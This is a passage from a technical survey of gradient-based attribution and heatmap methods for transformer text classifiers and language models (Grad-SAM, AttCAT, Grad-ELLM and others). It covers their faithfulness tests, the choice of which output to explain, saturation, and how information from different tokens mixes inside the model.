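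Their explanation of the gradient also overlooks that attention weights add up to one, so a token can only receive more attention if another receives less. Suppose a head gives "superb" a weight of 0.6 and "film" a weight of 0.4, with gradients of 3 and 1. Both gradients are positive, so Grad-SAM gives "film" a positive score of 0.4. But moving 0.1 of the attention from "superb" to "film" would lower the logit by about 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

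The 0.4 makes more sense as a contribution. It estimates how much the value vector of "film" adds to the logit through this head, compared with a zero vector in its place. On this reading, a negative product is evidence against the class, and clipping removes it.

### Chefer and colleagues: multiplying through the blocks

A word's information can also reach the classification token indirectly, through another word. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, traces these routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive blocks. Its map is the same for every class because it uses only attention weights.

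Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication but replaced the attention weights with a quantity that depends on the class. For each weight they compute a relevance Rᵢⱼ by dividing the class score backwards through the layers, a variant of LRP. They multiply the relevance by the gradient, remove negative values and average over heads:

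Āᵢⱼ = Iᵢⱼ + average over heads of max(Gᵢⱼ × Rᵢⱼ, 0)

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection that lets each token keep its own information. The final map is the classification token's row in the product of all the blocks' matrices, with the last block's matrix on the left.

Suppose that "film" receives 0.5 from "superb" in the first block, and the classification token receives 0.4 from "film" in the second. Multiplying the matrices gives "film" a score of 0.4 and "superb" a score of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adding the entries each word contributed, as Grad-SAM does, would rank "superb" first, with 0.5 against 0.4. But multiplying the matrices counts the later blocks twice, because each gradient already measures the effect on the final logit through those blocks.

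As with Grad-CAM-Text, the result depends on whether the values are clipped before or after they are combined. The paper's formula can be read either way, but the text around it suggests clipping first.

Skip connections created a further difficulty. Suppose the incoming vector supplies 1,000 and the attention output supplies −999, for a sum of 1. The ordinary relevance rule gives the two branches these same values, and such values can grow without limit from block to block. Chefer and colleagues rescale the branch totals so that neither is negative and they still add up to the incoming relevance. Each branch here receives about 0.5, so the totals no longer show that the attention output counted against the class.

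The paper tested the method mostly on images, by segmenting objects and deleting pixels. Its text benchmark measured how well the map picked out passages that people had marked as the reason for a decision, so it tested plausibility. The paper reported a clear advantage over existing methods on both images and text.

### AttCAT: keeping the signs

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, returned to token vectors. They argue that attention weights ignore the size of the vectors being weighted and leave out the skip connection, which carries a large part of the information in BERT. For token i in one block, with vector hᵢ, their score is:

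āᵢ × Σ꜀ hᵢ(c) × ∂S/∂hᵢ(c)

The sum multiplies each number in the vector by its gradient, so it is gradient times input applied to an inner layer. The factor āᵢ is the token's attention weight averaged over heads. AttCAT adds the scores from all blocks without clipping them, so words that count against the class keep their negative scores.

BERT classified "I do not like this movie" as negative, and "not" scored 0.72 while "like" scored −0.37. A method that clips negative values could show "not", but it would leave out "like" or, depending on where it clips, colour it as weak support.

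Qiang and colleagues use the same sentence to argue for adding scores across blocks rather than multiplying them. The scores shrink towards the end of the network and are all zero in the last block, so multiplying would reduce the earlier scores to zero. They attribute the decline to token vectors becoming more alike in deeper blocks. A simpler explanation for the zeros in the last block is that only the classification token has a path to the logit there, so the gradient at every word must be zero. A block of zeros also wouldn't erase the earlier scores in Chefer and colleagues' formula, because the identity matrix passes them through unchanged.

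They compared the methods on BERT with a deletion test on six datasets: four of reviews (SST2, Amazon, Yelp and IMDB), one of question pairs that may be paraphrases (QQP), and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The figures below give the average drop in the predicted class's probability as they deleted increasing shares of the top-scoring words. A larger drop is better.

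| Method | SST2 | QQP | MNLI | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Attention rollout | 0.286 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.331 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.351 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.346 | 0.439 | 0.310 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.354 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.415 | 0.434 | 0.421 |
| AttCAT without attention | 0.352 | 0.134 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
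| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.528 |

AttCAT was best on five datasets, but its lead was large only on IMDB. Neither of the two older gradient designs was consistently better than the other. Part of AttCAT's advantage over plain attention probably comes from its signs, which separate evidence from counter-evidence. Deleting words by an unsigned ranking removes both, and removing counter-evidence pushes the probability back up. The comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much the probability would fall if words were deleted at random.

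On SQuADv2, a question-answering dataset, Qiang and colleagues counted how many words of the correct answer appeared among the 20 highest-scoring tokens. For BERT, AttCAT's top 20 included an average of 1.65 answer words out of a possible 3.84, compared with 1.27 for attention weights and 0.48 for rollout. This mainly tests whether the map highlights the answer, as a reader would expect it to.

All these text results are now mostly of historical interest, because they concern BERT and its relatives, which read a whole text at once and choose from a fixed set of classes. The main change in language models since then is that they generate text. In image research, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on activation maps in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. They describe a shift from explaining one class score in one coarse layer towards methods that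 combine layers, compare classes or work with individual tokens.

### Grad-ELLM: one map per generated token

A decoder-only language model such as Llama generates one token at a time, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model has no classification token and computes the logits for the next token from the vector at the last position, so each generated token needs its own map.

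Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method for this setting, called Grad-ELLM. At each step they take the logit of the token being generated. In each chosen block, they compute its gradient with respect to the attention output at the last position. This gives a weight w꜀ for each number, or channel, of that output. Write vᵢ for the value vector of input token i and λᵢ for its attention weight. Its score in the block is:

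Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ꜀ w꜀ × λᵢ × vᵢ(c))

They then combine the scores from the chosen blocks and normalise them.

Grad-ELLM's formula is similar to Grad-SAM's. The attention output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so the gradient of the logit with respect to λᵢ is Σ꜀ w꜀ × vᵢ(c). The expression inside the ReLU is therefore the attention weight times its gradient, as in Grad-SAM. But Grad-SAM clips each head separately and uses the attention of all tokens, while Grad-ELLM adds up the heads before clipping and uses only the last position's attention.

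Because softmax concentrates attention on a few tokens, Huang and Chan also replace the attention weights with the raw similarities between query and keys, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For similarities of 6, 4 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, while rescaling gives 1, 0.67 and 0, so the second token's weight rises from 14% to 67% of the first's. Huang and Chan argue that this reveals tokens that probably contain similar information to the ones the model attended to. Even if they do, the map gives weight to tokens that the model mostly ignored, which is hard to reconcile with faithfulness.

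The derivation treats each block as attention plus a skip connection and leaves out the feed-forward network. The map also shows only what the last position receives directly, from vectors that earlier blocks have already mixed.

*DEX-AR* (2026), a related method for models that write text about pictures, also takes gradients with respect to the last token's attention weights at each generation step. It weights each head by how strongly its gradients favour the picture over the text.

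### Comparing maps that keep different amounts of text

Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM with modified versions of two faithfulness measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Zhao and Shan introduced the originals, which avoid a hard cut-off between important and unimportant words by using attribution scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90% of the time and otherwise has it replaced by zeros. In Soft-NC, the same token's embedding is replaced by zeros 90% of the time.

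Both measures then compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let D₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero, D_keep the distance under Soft-NS and D_remove the distance under Soft-NC:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

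Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC a version of comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

A method that gives words higher scores overall keeps more of them under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC, so it can improve its result on either metric without selecting better words. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and Grad-ELLM kept 62, while the other methods kept between 8 and 21. Grad-ELLM had the highest Soft-NS, at 0.138, but random scores came second, at 0.132.

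The modified versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every method keep or remove the same expected share of tokens, π. They raise all of a method's scores for a text to a common power α, chosen so that the average equals π, which preserves the ranking. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09. The second set of scores is the square of the first, so both methods rank the words identically. Without this adjustment, though, the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 0.99. With π set to 0.5, the second method's α is one half, which turns its scores into those of the first. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

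The Grad-ELLM experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the two film-review datasets, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about why things happen in a story (TellMeWhy), and biographies to continue (WikiBio). On π-Soft-NS, Grad-ELLM scored lower than most of the other methods, with 0.487 on Llama against 0.505 for the best. On π-Soft-NC, it had the highest average on both models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

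| Average π-Soft-NC | Llama 8B | Llama 8B without BoolQ | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Attention weights | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.420 |

(DeepLIFT traces differences from a baseline input back through the network, and Value Zeroing replaces one token's representation at a time with zeros and reruns the model.)

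Grad-ELLM's lead on the smaller Llama depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 and random scores reached 1.888. Values above 1 arise when removing some words changes the output more than removing all of them. Without BoolQ (second column), Grad-ELLM falls behind the three other methods in the table. On Mistral its lead over DeepLIFT is 0.003, and on the SST2 reviews random scores beat every method. Huang and Chan themselves note that attribution methods outperform random scores only when π is above roughly one half.

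They also tuned Grad-ELLM for the test. For each dataset and model, they tried combining 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 blocks and chose the number that did best on these same measures, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings. In an ordinary insertion test, which adds words back in order of their scores, Grad-ELLM on average beat only random scores and ReAGent, a method that replaces words using a second language model. Its clearest advantage is speed. On Llama it took 0.32 seconds per review, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients) and 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing.

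None of the comparisons includes Grad-SAM, AttCAT or the method of Chefer and colleagues. Grad-ELLM is newer and suits current models better, but we don't know whether its maps are more faithful than those methods' maps would be on the same decoder.

### One name, many maps

The four designs state most of their choices, but many papers that apply Grad-CAM to image transformers don't. Wall and colleagues searched three open collections of papers and found 175 that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on a transformer. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM at all. Another 18 cited a paper that justified an adaptation but didn't say they used that adaptation. Only 26, about 15%, justified their own adaptation or explicitly followed an earlier one.

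Those 26 papers contain 13 distinct methods. Six build the map from token vectors and seven from attention weights, so even the careful papers use the same name for different calculations. For five of the 13 methods, the papers still don't identify the exact place in the transformer block.

Wall and colleagues applied the variants to a single photograph of a dog, which the model had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. The example shows how an author could pick a convincing map from more than a hundred candidates, even without meaning to. One photograph can't show which variant is the most faithful, and Wall and colleagues don't claim that it does.

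The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Chefer and colleagues compared their method with a version of Grad-CAM that uses the classification token's attention in the last layer, because this was the best way they found to apply Grad-CAM. Their result therefore shows only that their method outperformed this version.

Most of these ambiguities apply to text by the same reasoning, since the blocks are the same. The four designs for transformers already differ at nearly every step:

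| Design | What the map is built from | Gradient taken at | Negative values | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | Attention weights | Attention weights | Clipped for each weight | Averaged |
| Chefer and colleagues | Relevance of attention weights | Attention weights | Clipped in each block | Multiplied |
| AttCAT | Token vectors and attention weights | Token vectors | Kept | Added |
| Grad-ELLM | Value vectors and rescaled attention | Attention output at the last position | Clipped after adding heads | Some or all, chosen per dataset |

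Text tokens don't have to be folded back into a grid as image tokens do, but they raise other difficulties. If a model splits "superb" into two pieces, adding their scores gives the word a stronger colour than averaging them. Barkan and colleagues exclude the classification, separator and padding tokens from the ranking; keeping them would leave less colour for the words. In a decoder, the instructions in the prompt also receive scores, so an author has to say whether the map's normalisation included them.

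The order of an attention weight's two indices can change the result. For Barkan and colleagues, the first index is the token that receives attention, whereas for Qiang and colleagues it is the token that gives it. A programmer who combined the formula from one paper with the matrix from the other would rank words by the attention they give instead of the attention they receive.

Grad-SAM would also need changes to the method itself to work on a decoder, although Barkan and colleagues describe it as applicable to any architecture with self-attention. In a decoder, the first token can receive attention from every position, while the last can receive it only from itself. Summing the clipped scores over all positions therefore gives early tokens more chances to add to their total, regardless of how much they contribute to the answer.

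## Classes and confidence mixed at the output

Most of the maps described so far explain the logit of a single class. But a classifier picks the class with the highest logit, and a word can raise one class's logit while raising another's by more. A developer who asks why a review was classified as negative can therefore get different maps depending on whether the gradient is taken of a logit, a probability, a log probability or the difference between two logits.

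### Four outputs for one text

In the toy example, "film" contributes 0 to the positive logit and 1 to the negative logit, so it contributes −1 to the difference, positive minus negative. Deleting it raises the positive probability from 0.27 to 0.5. A map of the positive logit does not highlight "film", although the word is part of the reason for the negative prediction.

The definition of the softmax shows how the outputs are related. Write zₖ for the logit of class k, pₖ for its probability, and c for the class to explain. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives:

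log p꜀ = z꜀ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The gradient of the last term is the sum of exp(zₖ) × ∇zₖ over all classes, divided by the sum of exp(zₖ). Since exp(zₖ) divided by that sum is pₖ, the result is:

∇log p꜀ = ∇z꜀ − Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ

The gradient of a class's log-probability is thus the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. In the toy example, the two logit gradients are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their weighted average is about (0.27, 0.46). Subtracting it from (1, −1) leaves (0.73, −1.46). The gradient of the probability itself is p꜀ times this difference, or about (0.20, −0.39).

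The dot product of each gradient with the embeddings gives these scores:

| Output explained | superb | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Positive logit minus negative logit | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Log of the positive probability | 2.19 | −2.19 | −0.73 |
| Positive probability | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.20 |

The last three rows are multiples of one another, as they always are with two classes, so they produce the same heatmap once software has scaled the colours. With more classes, the probability and its logarithm still give the same heatmap, but a logit difference depends on which other class the developer picks for comparison. The log-probability includes every other class, weighted by its probability. If a topic classifier gives a text 0.60 for sport, 0.39 for politics and 0.01 for science, the log-probability map for sport mostly shows what separates sport from politics.

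The same relation holds for activation maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map of a probability, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and each other class's logit map.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that attribution should in most cases use the gradient of a class's probability rather than its logit, because the usual training loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class. The gradient of that probability therefore captures an input's whole effect on the loss. The gradient of the class's logit doesn't, because the other logits also affect the loss. Lerma and Lucas also found Grad-CAM software that uses the probability, although the original method uses the logit, so a reader can't tell from the name "Grad-CAM"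 which output a map explains.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the softmax multiplies the top and bottom of its fraction by the same factor. The amount may vary from one text to the next. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function g of the input to all the logits therefore changes every logit gradient by ∇g but leaves the probabilities the same for every input.

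In the toy classifier, for example, adding (0, 10) to both weight vectors makes them (1, 9) for positive and (0, 11) for negative. The logits for "superb dull film" rise from 1 and 2 to 21 and 22, and the probabilities stay at 0.27 and 0.73. But the contributions of "superb", "dull" and "film" to the positive logit change from 3, −2 and 0 to 3, 8 and 10. A map of that logit would now show "dull" as strong support for a positive review. The contributions to the difference between the logits are still 3, −3 and −1.

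Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same to a trained image network, VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In their examples, Grad-CAM maps of the logit moved to that corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps of the probability didn't change.

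The original class activation map has the same weakness because it uses the class weights directly. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding a constant to one filter's weight for every class brightens the map wherever that filter is active, and that subtracting a large enough constant turns supporting regions into opposing ones. The paper proposes copying the network's final layers and retraining the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The map is then drawn from the copy, while the original layers still make the prediction. On a set of bird photographs with ResNet-50, keeping only the highlighted parts of each picture lowered the predicted class's score by an average of 44% before this change and 14% after it. On car photographs with VGG-16, however, the change made the original activation map worse, increasing the average drop from 31% to 44%. The method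 also has a drawback in principle, because the map comes from weights that had no part in the prediction.

These shifts were constructed deliberately, and it is less clear how much ordinary training produces them. Lerma and Lucas note that the training loss has zero gradient with respect to a shared shift, so the loss doesn't remove one. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would tend to shrink it. None of these papers measures how large the shared part is in a text classifier. But the shared part is easy to remove by subtracting the mean logit from each logit before taking the gradient. In both versions of the toy classifier, this leaves (0.5, −1) as the gradient for the positive class.

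### What logit gradients might measure instead

Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of a picture, which is odd if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on a different reading of the logits. The softmax divides exp(z꜀) by a sum over the classes. Bayes' rule does the same with the joint probability of an input and a class to get the probability of the class given the input. One can therefore treat exp(z꜀), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of a picture and class c. If all classes are equally common, the logit gradient is the direction in which the picture would become more typical of its class. Srinivas and Fleuret call this the implicit density model.

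The classifier's decisions are compatible with this reading but don't determine the density. Shifting the classifier's scores can leave its probabilities unchanged while changing the density they imply. The argument therefore also requires that training happens to bring the implicit density close to the real distribution of pictures in each class. Srinivas and Fleuret predict that improving this match will improve gradient maps and worsening it will degrade them.

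They tested the prediction by training an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first version used ordinary training. The second used score matching, which pulls the gradients of the implicit log-density towards those of the real data. The third added a term meant to worsen that match, and the fourth added a penalty on large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient that increases a class's logit, and had a separate classifier label the resulting pictures.

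| Training | Accuracy on test pictures | Generated pictures labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Worsened match | 74.9% | 16.4% |

To test the maps, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the picture's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the one with the worsened match did worst. Some of these networks might cope better with damaged pictures, so the researchers also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The maps from the score-matched and penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. This fits better with the idea that logit gradients partly reflect what pictures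 of a class look like than with the idea that they record how one particular network decides.

The density explanation is less secure. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable pictures although it doesn't aim at the data distribution, so smoother gradients, rather than density, might account for the better maps. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy pictures than to real ones, which suggests a poor match to the data distribution in the kind of network whose sensible maps the explanation was meant to cover. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a match at all.

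The argument about shifts applies unchanged to text classifiers, because they use the same softmax. The density explanation would need a separate test for text. Words don't vary continuously as pixels do, so real texts occupy only isolated points in embedding space, and the gradient has no smooth distribution to match. If logit gradients highlight sensible words, it may be for a different reason.

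Srinivas and Fleuret also advise scoring deletion tests by the change in probability or accuracy, not in the logit. This advice applies to text. In the shifted toy classifier, deleting "dull" lowers the positive logit from 21 to 13 but raises the positive probability from 0.27 to 0.88, so a test based on the logit would confirm the misleading map.

### Softmax-GradCAM: letting the classes compete

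Starting from the probability can also be a deliberate way to separate classes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, used it to find the outlines of objects with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Its classes are whatever phrases the user supplies. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the score for "boat" tended to include the water. Softmax-GradCAM instead puts the scores for a list of phrases through a softmax and takes the gradient of the target phrase's probability. If aₖ(j) is the ordinary Grad-CAM weight of filter k for class j, the new weight for class c is:

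αₖ = p꜀(1 − p꜀) × aₖ(c) − Σ p꜀pⱼ × aₖ(j), summed over the other classes j

For example, a filter that responds to water might have an ordinary weight of 2 for "boat" and 3 for "water". Grad-CAM on the "boat" logit counts the filter as support for "boat". If both phrases have a probability of 0.5, Grad-CAM on the "boat" probability gives the filter a weight of 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the filter counts against "boat".

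Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between the maps and the true outlines, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images, the average overlap was 49.4% without the softmax and 53.3% with a softmax over the dataset's 20 classes. Adding phrases for common backgrounds raised it to 58.6%. For trains, which are easily confused with the railway under them, the overlap rose from 43.8% to 57.5%.

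Comparing a map with outlines tests its plausibility, because outlines show where the object is. If CLIP recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful map of the score for "boat" ought to include the water. Adding "water" as a rival changes the question to why the picture matches "boat" better than "water", so the choice of rivals has to be reported along with the map. *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes including only the background phrases and the classes present in the picture, which requires knowing the picture's labels in advance.

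A sentiment classifier has a fixed set of classes, so the alternatives to its prediction are already defined. A language model that answers "positive" or "negative" has a softmax over its whole vocabulary, but an explanation of its answer could compare only those two words. Contrastive explanations do this by explicitly naming one alternative.

Competition between classes also seems to help beyond CLIP. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) identifies the use of logits as a main cause of maps that highlight irrelevant regions. Comparing the attributions for several classes improved 18 attribution methods on seven image architectures, by up to a factor of two. One of the tests, the grid-pointing game, places pictures of different classes side by side and checks whether the map highlights the right one. A method that subtracts what the classes share has an advantage in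 such a test, whether or not it describes the network's computation more accurately.

The advice on which output suits which method is contradictory. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for methods that average gradients and logits for Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when it starts from a probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite on image models, where activation maps did better with probabilities and methods that average gradients did better with logits. Plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. For text, it is probably sensible to choose the output that matches the question and check whether the map changes with another output.

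### Faint gradients in a confident classifier

The log-probability removes the shared part of the logits but brings in the classifier's confidence. The log-odds of class c are log(p꜀/(1 − p꜀)), which with two classes is simply the difference between the logits. Differentiating them shows that:

∇log p꜀ = (1 − p꜀) × ∇log(p꜀/(1 − p꜀))

As the probability approaches one, the factor 1 − p꜀ approaches zero and the whole gradient shrinks with it. For the text "superb film", the toy classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.88, and the log-probability score of "superb" is 0.36. For "superb superb film", the probability rises to 0.993 and the score of each "superb" falls to 0.02, about one-eighteenth of its earlier value, even though the evidence for the positive class is stronger.

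Within one text, the factor is the same for every token, so scaling the colours removes it. However, it distorts comparisons of scores between texts and sums of gradients for several outputs. Suppose a language model generates a two-token answer and gives the first token a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.5. The gradients of the two log-probabilities carry factors of 0.01 and 0.5, so even if the log-odds gradients are equally large, the second token's gradient will dominate the summed map.

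Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show how much this factor can matter, though for gradients with respect to a model's parameters instead of its input embeddings. They use these gradients to trace a language model's answers back to its training documents. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each answer. In one test with 50 relevant documents per fact, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of them using log-probabilities and 35% using log-odds. Using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100%.

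The algebra is the same for input gradients, but the improvement may not be the same size. A document's gradient sums terms for many predicted tokens, each with its own factor, so confident predictions lose influence relative to the rest. A word heatmap for a single prediction has only one factor.

Noise also swamps small gradients more easily. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. So although shared shifts don't affect the log-probability, its gradient can still be unrelated to any change in the output that a user would notice.

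### Saturation inside the network

Using log-odds undoes the shrinking at the output, but gradients can also vanish at units inside the network. For example, a unit might compute min(1, a + b), where a and b are the signals from two negative words such as "dull" and "tedious". When a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A small change to either signal leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero, even though removing both words would lower the output to 0.

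Deleting one word at a time doesn't show that either word matters, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. In *Interpretability*, his lecture slides on language processing, Durrett describes the same case as a prediction that depends on "A OR B". Deletion shows that the words matter only when both are deleted together. Integrated gradients also gives them some credit, because it includes gradients from points where the sum is still below 1.

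Attention heads can saturate in a similar way. An attention weight A comes from a softmax, so its slope with respect to its own query-key score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when A is 0.99. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, almost no gradient flows back through the query-key score that produced that weight. Gradient can still flow through the value vector, so the token can still receive attribution for the information it passed on, but little for its effect on the attention weight.

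As a rule of thumb, it is reasonable to expect gradients to agree closely with ablation, which means switching off each of a network's inner components and measuring the change. Researchers who attribute outputs to these components often claim such agreement, with saturation as the main exception. However, much of the support comes from small tasks, and saturation is hard to dismiss as rare when training rewards a classifier for being confident.

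Agreement with ablation also doesn't show which output to explain. In the shifted toy classifier, gradient times input gives the words scores of 3, 8 and 10 for the positive logit, and deleting each word lowers that logit by the same amount. Yet "dull", despite its positive score, makes a positive verdict less likely. The two methods also agree in the saturated unit, where both give each word a score of zero.

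## Words and learned features mixed inside the model

A well-chosen output removes what the classes share, but its gradient still passes back through the whole model to reach the words. Other words in the same text, pretraining, and training examples that look nothing like the text all affect that gradient, and a word heatmap can't separate their influences.

### Every route from a word to the answer

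In a transformer, a word can affect the classification token directly or by way of other words. Write xⱼ for the embedding of token j, hᵢ for the vector at position i after some block, and S for the logit. By the chain rule:

∂S/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ)ᵀ ∂S/∂hᵢ

The sum includes every position i because attention can carry information from token j to any of them. Each matrix ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ is itself a sum over positions in the blocks below. Expanding these sums down to the input gives one term for every route through the text. With 20 tokens and 12 blocks, there are 20¹¹ routes from a word to the final classification token, or about 200 trillion, without counting the heads in each block separately.

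The toy classifier shows what this does to a map. Suppose an attention step replaces the vector of "film" with the average of "film" and "superb", and leaves the other two vectors alone. The vector at "film" becomes (2, 0.5). The classifier then adds up the three vectors as before, and the positive logit is 2.5. Gradient times input gives different scores depending on whether it uses the hidden vectors or the original embeddings:

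| Token | Score from the hidden vector | Score from the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 4.5 |
| dull | −2 | −2 |
| film | 1.5 | 0 |

The hidden map highlights "film", although the 1.5 at that position comes entirely from "superb". A score at a hidden position may therefore come from a word other than the one printed there. The embedding map correctly attributes the score to "superb", but it combines the 3 that went straight to the logit with the 1.5 that went through "film".

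The example also keeps the attention weights fixed. In a real transformer, these weights depend on the words, so the words can affect the logit by more routes, and the scores no longer have to add up to the logit.

Some of the lost detail can be recovered with little compute. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) changes how backpropagation combines the routes. Taking a maximum instead of a sum finds the route that carries the most gradient. Another variant computes an entropy, which is low if a few routes carry most of the gradient and high if it is spread over many. These statistics describe the mixture but don't separate it into individual contributions. Both take time proportional to the size of the network, as ordinary backpropagation does. The paper applied the framework to BERT on a subject-verb agreement task.

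### How much of a word stays in its place

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in BERT-base. For each hidden vector, they computed the gradient with respect to every input embedding, then divided each gradient's size by the total over all tokens to get each token's share. They ran this on 408 examples from a collection of sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens each.

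After the first block, the median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after the sixth block and 10.7% after the last. An even split over 58 tokens would give each about 1.7%, so the median after the last block was still roughly six times an even share. But some other token had a larger share at 18% of positions in the sixth block and at 30% in the last two.

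Most of the outside influence on a token came from nearby words, but the classification token drew mainly on words around the boundary between the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues connect this with BERT's pretraining, in which the model used that token to judge whether one sentence followed another.

In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each hidden vector back into its input embedding, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. Even in the last block, this picked out the right token 93% of the time. The two results are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because recognising a token takes much less information than accounting for everything in its vector. The vector for "film" can still be recognisable as "film" when most of its content comes from "superb".

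The shares measure sensitivity, although Brunner and colleagues call them contributions. They have no sign, so they don't indicate whether a neighbouring word reinforced or reversed a word's meaning. They also come from a model that had only general pretraining, and much of what a vector contains may not affect a classifier's output. Repeating the analysis on two other datasets gave similar results.

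### Different attention weights, same output

In long texts, many different sets of attention weights produce the same result, which limits their use as a record of the mixing. For example, an attention head might have single-number value vectors of 2 for "superb", 1 for "film" and 0 for "dull". Its output is 1 if it splits its attention equally between "superb" and "dull", and also 1 if it attends only to "film". If the logit rises one for one with this output, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gives the whole score of 1 to "superb" in the first case and to "film" in the second.

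Brunner and colleagues prove that this freedom generally exists when a text has at least two more tokens than a head has dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so the text needs at least 66 tokens, and many film reviews are longer than that. They propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the example, both sets of weights then become 0.4 for "superb", 0.2 for "film" and 0 for "dull".

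On Wikipedia passages, the corrected weights resembled the raw ones less as the texts got longer. A well-known peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared, which suggests that this attention had no effect on the output.

Different sets of attention weights can produce the same vector, and the later layers receive that vector whichever set produced it. A map that multiplies by attention weights, as Grad-SAM does, can therefore divide a score among the words in a way that makes no difference to the rest of the model. The map still isn't entirely arbitrary, because a trained network computes only one set of attention weights for a given text.

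### Language structure and task evidence

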